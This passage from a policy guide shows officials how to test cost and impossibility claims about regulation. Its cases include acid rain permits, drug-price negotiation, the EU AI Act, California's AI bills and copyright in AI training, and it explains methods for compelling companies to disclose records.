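The largest estimates tend to be towards the bottom of the table, where the evidence is weakest. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, noted that US agencies routinely counted the equipment and running costs of a new rule but not lost management time or discouraged investment, mostly because they lacked credible data. The omitted costs are real, but the economy-wide models the paper cites put the long-run cost of environmental regulation only 30% to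 50% above companies' direct spending. A claim that the wider loss is ten times the compliance cost therefore needs a good explanation.

### The counterfactual, and the assumption that drives an estimate

The cost of a rule is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Before the rule takes effect, a forecaster has to estimate both. Afterwards, anyone can observe what happens with the rule, but what would have happened without it still has to be estimated. Suppose a developer spends $30 million a year on safety testing under a new law. If it would have spent $25 million anyway, the law costs it $5 million. A company that reports the whole $30 million as the cost of the law overstates that cost by $25 million, even though its spending figure is accurate.

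Most cost estimates are multiplications, so an aide can usually take them apart in four steps:

1. Write the estimate as a product, such as companies affected × cost per company × share of that cost that is new × years.
2. Find where each input came from.
3. Look for the input with the widest plausible range. Halving any input halves the result, so the one that matters most is the one that nobody knows well.
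4. Put the other side's figure in its place and see how much of the disagreement disappears.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Regulations* describes a 2001 estimate by Mark Crain and Thomas Hopkins that put the total cost of federal regulation at $843 billion a year. For environmental rules, they used only the top of a government range of $96 billion to $170 billion, then adjusted it upward. But $435 billion of the total, more than half, was for economic rules and depended heavily on one earlier study, so an aide with an hour to check the estimate should read that study first.

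A study may also leave something out because its sponsor did not ask for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* reports that a later estimate by Nicole and Mark Crain omitted the benefits of regulation even where the figures were readily available. The Crains explained that the government office that commissioned the work had not asked for them.

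### Acid rain permits

In 1990 Congress ordered power plants to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and let them trade permits to emit it. The price of a permit for one ton roughly equals the cost of removing one more ton, so permit prices are an unusually clear check on forecasts of that cost.

Early industry estimates of permit prices ran as high as $1,500 a ton. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) estimates were closer but still too high. According to EPA's *Allowance Markets Assessment* (2009), forecasters initially expected $250 to $500 a ton from 1995 to 1999 and $500 to $1,000 from 2000. Permits sold for $100 to $200 in the first period, though they fell to $65 in 1996, and prices generally stayed below $200 until the end of 2003.

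Some of the savings came from better technology. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gases, captured about 95% of it, not the expected 80% to 85%, and plants learned to burn far more low-sulphur coal in old boilers than engineers had thought possible. But Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, traced much of the difference to railways. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 had let rail companies set their own rates, and the cost of hauling low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana fell sharply. Plants would have burned more of that coal even without an acid rain law, so forecasters had overestimated how much the law would need to cut emissions.

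Low permit prices do not mean that the whole programme cost less than forecast. Harrington and colleagues judged the forecast of total cost for the first period accurate, because utilities spent heavily on scrubbers and cut emissions early. Permits briefly reached about $1,600 in December 2005, but this does not vindicate the industry's $1,500 forecast, which was about a different law. By then the government had adopted a much stricter rule, and hurricanes had pushed up the price of natural gas.

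### The record on 28 rules

The best-known before-and-after comparison is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the published version of a 1999 study. It compares cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later figures. The forecasts came from regulators, not industry, and the researchers counted one as accurate if it fell within about 25% of the later figure.

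Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. Their forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost per ton of pollution removed, were often accurate for rules from the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, and the inaccurate ones were too high about as often as too low. But for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, regulators consistently overestimated unit costs.

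Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. If only 60 plants comply, the total is $12 million, even though the regulator predicted the cost per plant correctly. The public also gets only 60% of the expected benefit. As Harrington and colleagues put it, "Society pays less, and it gets less." Advocates who say that rules usually cost less than predicted are right about total costs, but part of the reason is that some rules did less than their supporters promised.

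In the EPA working paper *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011) doubts that even the finding about totals proves bias. Suppose nine rules cost $50 million each and a tenth costs $550 million. The average is $100 million, so a regulator who forecasts $100 million every time is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can also mislead. If a forecast of $100 million is followed half the time by a cost of $50 million and half the time by $150 million, the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 even though the forecasts have no bias. Simpson's own test did not detect bias, but he had only 18 usable comparisons, too few to rule out a moderate bias. His evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate is stronger.

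Industry's cost forecasts have a worse record. Simpson describes a 1997 study in which Hart Hodges examined cost estimates, mostly from industry, for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 estimates were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. But Harrington and colleagues point out that some of those later figures were also forecasts, not measured costs, so the study is less conclusive than it looks. An official can reasonably treat an industry figure as the top of a range, but should not assume that the true cost is half of it.

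### Why forecasts miss

Innovation is the usual explanation for overestimates of the harm regulation will do. Makers of vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical used to make plastics, met a 1974 exposure limit for 20% to 25% of the predicted direct cost, helped by a new process that reached the market within a year. When the US government was deciding how much of the chemical hexachlorobenzene to allow in cattle, it heard that a strict limit would mean destroying at least 17,000 animals, but farmers adapted and had to destroy only three.

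When regulators postpone a rule after companies protest, engineers can use the extra years to find cheaper ways to comply. The companies' original cost estimate might have been about right for a rule that took effect at once. An official who cites the low final cost as proof that the companies exaggerated should check how long they had to prepare.

Incomplete compliance explains other overestimates. Steel companies spent far less than predicted on a workplace rule for coke ovens, mainly because many of them did not fully comply. Agencies also often soften a proposal after public comments arrive without revising the cost estimate, so the estimate describes a rule that never took effect.

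Strategy can also inflate cost estimates, since the industry supplies most of the data. Companies complain when a regulator's figure is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high. An overestimate can still be honest. A company's analyst who is asked what a draft rule would cost may quote the price of equipment already on the market, because working out a cheaper option wastes money if the rule never passes.

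Estimates of what a rule will cost can also be too low, for several reasons. The EPA greatly overestimated how much a vehicle inspection programme would cut pollution, so each ton cost more to remove than expected. When it banned the pesticide aldicarb, farmers' substitutes worked much less well than it had predicted. Large public programmes, such as the clean-up of toxic waste sites, often grow beyond their first budget. A company can also gain by making a rule sound cheap. The chemical company DuPont held patents on substitutes for the gases that damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the phase-out of those gases as a chance to win customers. An AI developer that already runs the tests a bill would require has a similar reason to understate what they would cost a smaller rival.

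### Economic models that the oil industry paid for

Forecasts of wider economic loss usually come from consultants' models. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces the work of one consulting firm, Charles River Associates. The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups commissioned studies from the firm from 1991 onwards, and these predicted large losses from almost every US climate proposal of the next two decades. Speakers in Congress repeatedly quoted the studies, and one called the firm "independent".

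The results followed largely from the assumptions. For the 1997 study of the Kyoto climate treaty, the economists assumed the following:

- The economy was already performing as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to reduce growth.
- Companies would cut emissions mainly by using less energy, not by switching to cleaner sources.
- Once the cost of cutting emissions reached a ceiling, clean energy would become available, at six times the price of fossil fuel. In the optimistic case the price was four times as high. Neither would ever fall.
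- Avoiding climate change was worth nothing, because the model counted only costs.

The model then implied a carbon price of $200 to $350 a ton in 2010, rising to $430 to $580 in 2030. Paul Bernstein, one of the modellers, told Franta that the institute knew the models "would produce the results the API wanted". He still considers the cost analysis sound, but says it was suited to comparing climate policies, not to arguing against having any.

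Nobody can compare these forecasts with what happened, because the Senate never ratified the treaty and Congress passed none of the bills. The case against them therefore depends on their assumptions. One has clearly failed, at least for electricity, because new wind and solar plants are now often cheaper than new coal or gas plants. The 1991 report disclosed who had paid for it, but the lobbyists and legislators who quoted it often left that out.

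### Thirteen drugs or 135

Two expert estimates of the same harm can differ more than tenfold, as they did in the dispute over American drug prices. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some drugs. Lower prices reduce drug companies' revenue and so their incentive to develop new drugs. Both sides accept this but disagree about the size of the effect.

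The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes forecasts for Congress and does not recommend policy. In a letter to two Republican members of the House, CBO (2023) estimated that limits on drug prices would prevent 13 of the 1,300 new drugs it expected over 30 years, or 1%. Economists at the University of Chicago, however, predicted 135 fewer drugs by 2039. The Senate HELP Committee's *Dems Big Govt Price Controls Will Crush Biomedical Innovation*, a Republican paper, used the Chicago figure to attack the Democrats' plan and asked which diseases Democrats did not want to cure.

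The two estimates cover different periods, and the gap between them is wider when they are compared over the same one. CBO expected a loss of about 1 drug in the first decade, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. That comes to about 5 drugs over the period the Chicago estimate covers. The Chicago estimate of 135 is 27 times as many, as ACSH, a science advocacy group, reported.

Most of the gap comes from the assumed fall in revenue. Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie showed their method in a companion paper on antiviral drugs, *The Impact of HR 5376 on Antiviral Innovation and Patient Health* (2021). They assumed that revenue would fall by 15% and that each 1% of lost revenue would cut research spending by 1.5%, which gives a fall in research spending of about 23%. CBO expected global revenue from new drugs to fall by only 1% to 3%.

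Swapping the inputs shows how much each one matters. With CBO's revenue figure and the Chicago rule, research would fall by 1.5% to 4.5%. If the number of drugs fell in proportion, there would be 20 to 60 fewer over 30 years. With the Chicago revenue figure and the response implied by CBO's numbers, there would be 65 to 195 fewer. These are rough calculations, since the 15% is for antivirals and the two revenue figures may not cover the same sales. Even so, the main question for a lobbyist who quotes 135 is why revenue would fall so far.

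CBO gives three reasons why the fall would be small. Companies can set the launch price of a future drug with the law in mind, and negotiated prices apply only after about a decade on the market and only to Medicare. An official can check each of these against the text of the law. The Chicago economists' estimate was also for an earlier text, the House bill of November 2021, which would have penalised price rises in the private insurance market as well. The final law dropped that provision.

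Secondary sources added another error. ITIF's *The Inflation Reduction Act Is Negotiating the United States Out of Drug* (2025), from a technology policy think tank, pairs the predicted loss of 135 drugs with a nearly 45% fall in research spending. That percentage comes from an estimate for a different bill, HR 3, which was predicted to lead to the loss of 254 drugs.

CBO's figure has weaknesses too. The office first published a loss of about 10 drugs, then corrected it to about 15 in July 2022 because it had left out some effects of the bill. OHE, a British research organisation founded by the country's drug industry association, raises deeper problems in *Is the Revised Congressional Budget Office Model of New Drug Development*. It objects that the model treats the whole industry as one company, which develops any drug whose expected returns exceed its costs, even slightly, and that CBO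 assumes 44 new drugs a year indefinitely, although approvals have been rising. These points mostly suggest that CBO's number is too low. But if the number of new drugs doubled, a 1% loss would be 26 drugs, still far fewer than 135.

OHE's strongest criticism is that CBO counts only new drugs and ignores research into new uses for existing ones. Most of the evidence since 2022 concerns research into new uses. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Postapproval Cancer Trials Fell After Inflation Reduction Act* summarises a study that found a broad decline in industry-funded trials of cancer drugs already on the market. The decline was steeper for pills and other small-molecule drugs, which become eligible for negotiation after 7 years, than for biologics, which become eligible after 11. *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), from the industry-funded National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), cites the council's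 earlier finding of a similar drop in company-funded trials but none in government-funded ones. The government-funded trials are a sensible counterfactual, because a general slump in research would probably have reduced both kinds.

Other evidence points towards a small effect. CBO found that the share of venture capital going to drug companies rose after the law passed, although its data did not separate out early-stage research. Girvan, of the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity, a think tank, estimated that the first ten negotiated prices would lead to 0.62 fewer new drugs. Medicare will negotiate many more prices, so the total loss will be larger. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Crying Wolf* argues that the law is probably not harming innovation, but acknowledges that researchers lack public data on important details. However, *The Potentially Larger Than Predicted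 Impact of the IRA* (Philipson, Ling and colleagues, 2023), which the drug company Gilead helped to fund, says that early evidence "potentially suggests" bigger cutbacks than CBO predicted.

On balance, the law seems to have reduced some research on existing drugs, a harm that neither headline number measures. Counting new drugs will eventually test the Chicago forecast, which implies about eight fewer a year, or 18% of CBO's baseline. But it can hardly test CBO's forecast, because annual approvals ranged from 30 in 2011 to 59 in 2018, which is too much variation for anyone to detect the loss of one drug in a decade.

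### The €31 billion estimate for the EU AI Act

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The center is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose donors include large technology companies. That September the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, replied that the estimate misused CEPS's own figures. CEPS also had a stake, because it had led the cost study that the European Commission ordered to support the proposal.

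Both sides started from the same number. CEPS had calculated that meeting the Act's requirements would add about €29,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 AI system, or 17%. The Center for Data Innovation applied roughly that percentage to AI investment in general. CEPS made two objections:

- The duties behind the 17% apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission expected these to be 5% to 15% of all systems. On that assumption the €31 billion shrinks to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion.
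- The 17% describes a company that does none of what the Act requires. Many already test their systems and keep records. The Commission expected the extra cost to be €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or about 4%, which would bring the total down to between roughly €0.4 billion and €1.1 billion.

The objections are sound, but the 5% to 15% share of high-risk systems was also a guess, made by the Commission, which wanted the law to pass. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 real systems under the draft law. It found that 18% were high-risk and another 40% were unclear. If all the unclear ones turned out to be high-risk, the first correction would give €18 billion instead of at most €4.7 billion. Legal uncertainty is also a cost, and the Commission's estimate made little allowance for it.

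Nobody can yet settle by measurement whether the EU AI Act does harm, because its main duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks. No developer appears to have published what this costs. Meta declined to sign the voluntary code of practice for these duties, saying that the Act would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". That claim can be tested against release dates, which are public. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe and elsewhere on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. One launch is weak evidence, especially since the Commission could not impose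 fines until a year later. A regulator could compare release dates in Europe and elsewhere for every major model since then, and ask each developer how many staff hours it has spent complying with the code of practice.

### California and Colorado

In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the sponsor of California's SB 1047 that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill the next month, so the forecast was never tested. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since stayed in San Francisco and released several frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

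This is far from proof that the warnings about SB 1047 were false, though supporters of regulation may present it that way, because the two laws differ in the parts that companies said would hurt. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue over harms that a developer had not taken reasonable care to prevent. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Anthropic's disclosure in December also suggests that some of the models released in 2026 fell below SB 53's threshold for training compute. Developers' conduct since January therefore tests only predictions that SB 53 itself would stop releases or drive developers out, and so far it counts against those predictions. If Illinois brings its audit requirement into force, officials will have a better comparison for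 SB 1047.

Two of the claims about SB 1047 could be checked in 2024 from the text alone. The bill would still have applied to a developer that left California but did business there, so the threat to leave needed some other explanation. The bill's thresholds also gave reason to doubt warnings about start-ups. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that adapted someone else's model was responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million. Critics could fairly reply that small firms depend on models that large developers release for free, and that Meta, for example, might have released fewer of them. It would have been worth asking Meta which models it would have held back.

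Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In 2025 the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise think tank in the state, estimated that the law would reduce employment by about 40,000 jobs and economic output by about $7 billion by 2030. Each figure is roughly 1.3% of the state's total. Both are relative to a forecast without the law, so the estimate does not mean that 40,000 people would be dismissed.

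If 10,000 businesses each spent $50,000 a year on compliance, the total would be $500 million, a fourteenth of the institute's $7 billion estimate. Unless compliance costs far more than that, most of the estimate has to come from assumptions about how much the law would slow the use of AI and how much that use would have been worth. An aide should ask the institute to rerun its model with compliance costs alone.

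The estimate will never be tested, because legislators postponed the law and then amended it. Lower costs under the amended version would not mean that the institute was wrong, and its warning may be part of the reason the law changed.

Claims that regulation helps industry need the same checks. Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that environmental standards did not kill the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD". Tesla earned large sums by selling emissions credits to other carmakers, which supports part of the claim. But cheaper batteries and Chinese subsidies also helped the two companies, and Abiri would need to show what would have happened without the standards. He also cites a review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which is better evidence but supports a more modest conclusion.

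### Claims that something is impossible

One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something is impossible, whereas a cost forecast can be partly right. Claims of impossibility are therefore good ones to test, provided that everyone agrees beforehand on what would count as a counterexample. Such claims often mean only that something can't be done at today's prices. In 1986 nobody could make the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, but within about five years it was in the air conditioners of most new American cars.

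In evidence to a House of Lords committee, published in January 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It argued that copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, and that training only on century-old books would not produce systems that meet people's needs.

Read literally, the sentence is close to true but has little bearing on policy, because copyright covers this year's blog posts and most software, including work whose owners have given everyone permission to use it. The claim that matters for policy is that developers cannot build leading models using only works that are out of copyright or that they have permission to use.

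In June 2025 researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Toronto published a partial counterexample. They assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two models on it. The models, called Comma, have 7 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on a similar amount of text without such limits.

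The obvious objection is that these models are small. A standard approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. The larger run used 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^22 operations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model when OpenAI wrote to the Lords, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 240 times as many as the Common Pile models. Llama 2 was also well behind GPT-4. The Common Pile models therefore do not refute OpenAI's claim about leading models, but they do show that, at a small scale, training only on openly licensed text reduces quality only slightly. The unsolved problem is the quantity of such text. The Common Pile's eight terabytes are roughly 2 trillion tokens before filtering, and developers were already training on 15 trillion in 2024.

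A Swiss public project released a larger model, Apertus, in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly 75 times as many as the larger Comma run. The project left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, and applied those requests to older data too. Apertus was competitive with other fully open models, though not with the best commercial ones. Most of its text came from web pages whose owners had not objected, which is not the same as giving permission. Apertus is therefore good evidence against a claim that developers cannot honour opt-outs, but it does not show whether they can manage with licensed text alone.

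An official should look for newer and larger models of both kinds before repeating either result. The official should also ask how much of a new model's training text was generated by another model, because a developer could use only "clean" text that came from a system trained on everything else.

Even if the claim were true, it would not justify an exemption from copyright law, because developers can pay. OpenAI had signed licensing agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer before the Lords published OpenAI's evidence. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 pirated books. That sum was compensation for past copying, not the price of a licence, and licensing most of the web would involve millions of owners. But the settlement was less than a sixth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure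 in the third quarter of 2026. Policymakers could usefully ask OpenAI what licences would cost and which owners it could not reach, since they can test a claim about price against offers and contracts.

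## Obtaining evidence that only the company holds

A committee that wants to know what copyright licences would cost OpenAI has to get the figure from OpenAI. Many other tests also depend on records that only the developer has, such as salary records, power bills or logs of training runs. American officials have spent decades trying to get drug companies to disclose what it costs to develop a new medicine. Their attempts are a good guide to what each method can reveal.

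### The cost of a new drug

Drug companies often defend high prices by citing research costs. Their best-known figures come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university research centre in Boston that the industry partly funds.

DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski (2003), in *The price of innovation*, asked 24 companies for confidential spending records. Twelve agreed to take part, and ten supplied data that the researchers could use, covering 68 randomly chosen drugs. The researchers then made two adjustments:

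- Only about one drug in five that enters human testing reaches the market, so they added the cost of the failures to that of the successes. This gave $403 million of actual spending for each approved drug.
- Investors could have earned a return elsewhere, so the researchers added 11% a year from the date of spending to the date of approval. At that rate, $1 million spent ten years before approval counts as $2.8 million. This raised the total to $802 million.

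In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) used the same method on 106 drugs from ten companies. They estimated actual spending of $1.4 billion per approved drug, or about $2.6 billion including the 10.5% a year that investors could have earned elsewhere. Economists routinely count this forgone return as a cost, but a lobbyist who says that companies "spend" $2.6 billion on each drug nearly doubles the actual spending.

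Outsiders cannot check either figure, because the companies own the data and the researchers are not allowed to share them. The medical journal Prescrire called the 2003 sample secret.

Olivier Wouters of the London School of Economics (LSE) and his colleagues tried to estimate the cost of developing a new drug without the companies' help. LSE's *Average cost of developing a new drug* describes how they searched the financial reports that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). US regulators approved 355 new drugs from 2009 to 2018, and the researchers found usable figures for 63 of them, mostly from small and medium-sized companies. Larger companies tend to report only their total research spending. The reports also did not show how much had been spent on failed drugs, so the researchers estimated it from published success rates. In 2020 they reported a median cost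 of $985 million in the medical journal *JAMA*, including a return of 10.5% a year on the money invested.

Comparing $985 million with $2.6 billion exaggerates the disagreement, because the first figure is a median and the second is a mean, which a few very expensive drugs pull up. Wouters's mean was $1.3 billion and the Tufts mean, in the same year's dollars, was $2.8 billion, so the means differ about twofold. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* suggests that large companies run more expensive trials and that the Tufts researchers assumed a lower success rate.

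A newer method works around the gap in large companies' reports. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025) divided each company's total research spending, taken from its SEC reports, by the number of months patients spent in its trials. For 38 drugs, this gave a median development cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. Leaving out two drugs lowered the mean by 26%.

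### Congress's auditors against Merck

In 1973 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, persuaded Merck and five other drug companies to cooperate in a study of the industry. The GAO at first agreed to keep figures for individual companies and drugs anonymous. Senators Gaylord Nelson and Edward Kennedy insisted on publication, and the voluntary study collapsed.

The GAO then turned to its contracts with the companies. All six had sold drugs to the government under terms that let the GAO examine "directly pertinent" records, so in 1974 it demanded their cost data. Five sued, and in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the auditors could see direct costs, such as materials and labour, but not the costs of research, marketing or administration. The decision rested largely on the word "directly", which a congressman had added to the law in 1951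 to limit "snooping". Direct costs made up only about 9% of a drug's cost, and the auditors could not see the spending that companies cited to justify their prices.

Congress could have required contractors to open all their cost records as a condition of doing business with the government, as Merck accepted. The companies won because the 1951 law did not require this.

A few years later, *Pharmaceutical R&D* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined an earlier Tufts estimate of $231 million that industry spokesmen often quoted. After the GAO's experience, the office decided that collecting its own data on individual drugs was not feasible. It warned that a company that understood how officials might use the study could overstate its costs without being detected.

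The office therefore compared the Tufts figures with data that were harder to distort. The figures were consistent with the industry's total research spending per new drug introduced, and with trends in staffing and the size of clinical trials. The office concluded that the estimate of actual spending was reasonably accurate. It also showed that the cost per drug depends heavily on how cost is defined. In 1990 dollars, companies spent about $65 million per new drug after tax savings and $127 million before them. Adding a high rate of return to the pre-tax figure gave $359 million.

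| Method | What it revealed | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tufts researchers' confidential survey | Spending on individual drugs, including failures | The records, so outsiders could not detect an overstatement |
| Wouters's search of public filings | Figures for 63 drugs that anyone can check | Most drugs from large companies, and actual spending on failures |
| GAO's contract audit | Manufacturing costs | Research and marketing costs |
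| Office of Technology Assessment's comparison | Whether the average was plausible | The cost of any one drug |

Officials can use the last method on AI developers that file with the SEC. Anthropic's filing gives its total spending on computing but not the cost of each model. An official who hears a claim about a model's training cost can at least check that it fits within the total.

### Seven ways to get the records

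These are the main options, in rough order of force. The times are approximate, and the costs are those that fall on government.

| Option | Legal basis | Speed | Cost | Use involving AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | None needed | Days or weeks | Almost none | Anthropic's December 2026 statement on training compute |
| Data under a confidentiality agreement | A contract, backed by laws against leaking trade secrets | Weeks or months | Lawyers and secure storage | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test new models before release |
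| Independent audit | A contract or a statute | Months | Low if the company pays | METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic |
| Condition on a benefit | The law or contract that grants the benefit | Quick, once the rule exists | Low | Texas's 2025 rules for large electricity users |
| FTC section 6(b) order | Federal Trade Commission Act | 45 days for answers, about a year for a report | Staff time | Orders to five companies in 2024 and seven in 2025 |
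| Subpoena | Congress's power to investigate, or an agency's statute | Weeks if the company complies, years if it fights | Potentially high | The FTC's 2023 demand for OpenAI's records on consumer harm |
| EU AI Act information request | Article 91 of the Act | The European Commission sets the deadline | Staff time | Enforceable only since August 2026 |

A confidentiality agreement lets an official see the data but may prevent the official from citing them, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows. The official and the company can partly avoid this by agreeing beforehand on what the official may publish, such as a range or whether a figure exceeds a threshold.

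Disclosure conditions are probably the most underused option. A company that wants a permit, subsidy or exemption has a reason to answer quickly, and the government needs only the power to refuse. The 2025 Texas law on grid connections, for example, requires large electricity users to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. *Bowsher* shows that a phrase like "directly pertinent" invites a lawsuit, so a condition should cover "all records that support the applicant's factual claims, including internal forecasts".

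Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a study even if it suspects no wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their partnerships, as Executive Gov reported. It also asked what the companies had told other governments on the same subjects. A legislator's aide can ask this too, since a company may describe its business differently to European and US officials.

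In September 2025 the FTC sent orders about chatbots and children to seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, according to Claims Journal (2025). The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) is a useful template for other officials:

- A company official must swear to the answers.
- The company has 14 days to say which questions it cannot fully answer and who holds the missing information.
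- If an answer is incomplete, the company must explain why.
- The company must hand over the documents it relied on when preparing its answers.
- The FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

A legislator can ask the FTC to open a study but cannot require it to. The FTC also tends to send its orders to fewer than ten companies, because asking ten or more the same questions generally requires clearance from the White House budget office.

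The Office of Technology Assessment found that courts will seldom interfere with a congressional subpoena if it relates to possible legislation, and that business confidentiality is not enough to block one. But only committees can issue subpoenas, and companies can spend months negotiating over which documents to produce and who may read them.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request information to check whether developers of general-purpose models are complying with it, but not to test lobbyists' claims about talent or China. Officials could still check much of one disputed claim, which Jared Kaplan made about Claude, because developers must document the computing used to train each model and its known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission has already used a similar power under the Digital Services Act. In May 2024 it gave Microsoft ten days to supply documents on the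 risks of generative AI in Bing, after Microsoft had left an earlier request partly unanswered.

### When silence counts as evidence

A refusal to provide data can be informative. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it, but may say nothing. Buyers expect a seller with good news to share it, so they treat silence as bad news.

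Suppose ten developers ask for new power plants, and signed customer contracts cover 10% of one developer's request, 20% of the next one's, and so on up to 100%. Each developer can prove its figure at no cost. If all ten stay silent, an official can only assume the average, 55%, so the five developers with 60% or more publish their figures. The average of the remaining five is 30%, so the developers with 40% and 50% publish too. This continues until only the developer with 10% has a reason to stay silent, and the official can infer its figure without seeing it.

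The argument assumes that publishing proof does a developer little harm. Suppose instead that publishing harms a developer as much as a 25-percentage-point drop in the official's estimate of its figure would, perhaps because rivals learn its plans. Then only the four developers with figures of 70% or more publish. The other six have figures from 10% to 60%, averaging 35%, so silence still suggests a low figure, but much less strongly.

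Proof can be costly for several reasons:

- The data may contain real trade secrets, such as chip prices or the design of a training run.
- Publication may create a security risk, for example by revealing the layout of a data centre or the results of a test for dangerous abilities.
- The company may never have recorded the data in a usable form. The drug companies that declined to join the 2003 Tufts survey cited the expense of retrieving old records, recent mergers and changes in their accounting systems.
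- A figure that helps with one audience may hurt with another. Proof that a developer urgently needs power could also tell investors that it cannot serve its customers.

An official can remove most of these excuses one at a time. If a developer will not publish a figure, the official can offer to read it in confidence. If the developer objects to that, the official can suggest that an outside accountant confirm only whether the figure is above a threshold. If the developer refuses all of these offers without giving a reason specific to the data, the figure would probably hurt its case. This inference is stronger when the developer raised the subject itself. Wouters said that drug companies that cite their costs to justify prices "need to make their data available for public scrutiny".

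### Penalties for false answers

Milgrom's argument also assumes that sellers can stay silent but cannot lie. In practice, this is roughly true only if a false answer has serious consequences for the seller.

When Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it said twice that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to Facebook identities. The Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) concluded that the matching had been technically possible in 2014, that Facebook staff had known this, and that the breach was "at least negligent".

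The fine was far larger than the previous record for this offence, which Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook 110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017) gives as €50,000, also the legal maximum until 2004. The limit is now 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. Facebook paid about half of that because it cooperated, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*. Even so, the fine was less than 1% of the roughly $19 billion Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp, and the approval stood. A company that expected a false answer to save such a deal might consider the fine worth paying.

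The Commission let the approval stand because it had also assessed the deal on the assumption that Facebook could match the accounts, and had found no serious harm to competition. Officials can do the same with any claim they cannot verify in time. If they would make the same decision even if the claim were false, they can go ahead and check the claim later.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

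That is a small sum for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, although a public finding that it had lied about safety might cost it much more. The rule's narrow subject matter is a bigger limitation, because a developer could invent a talent shortage, exaggerate its need for electricity or misstate what SB 53 costs it without breaking the rule. The EU's penalties are heavier. A developer that gives the European Commission misleading information in response to a request under the AI Act can be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

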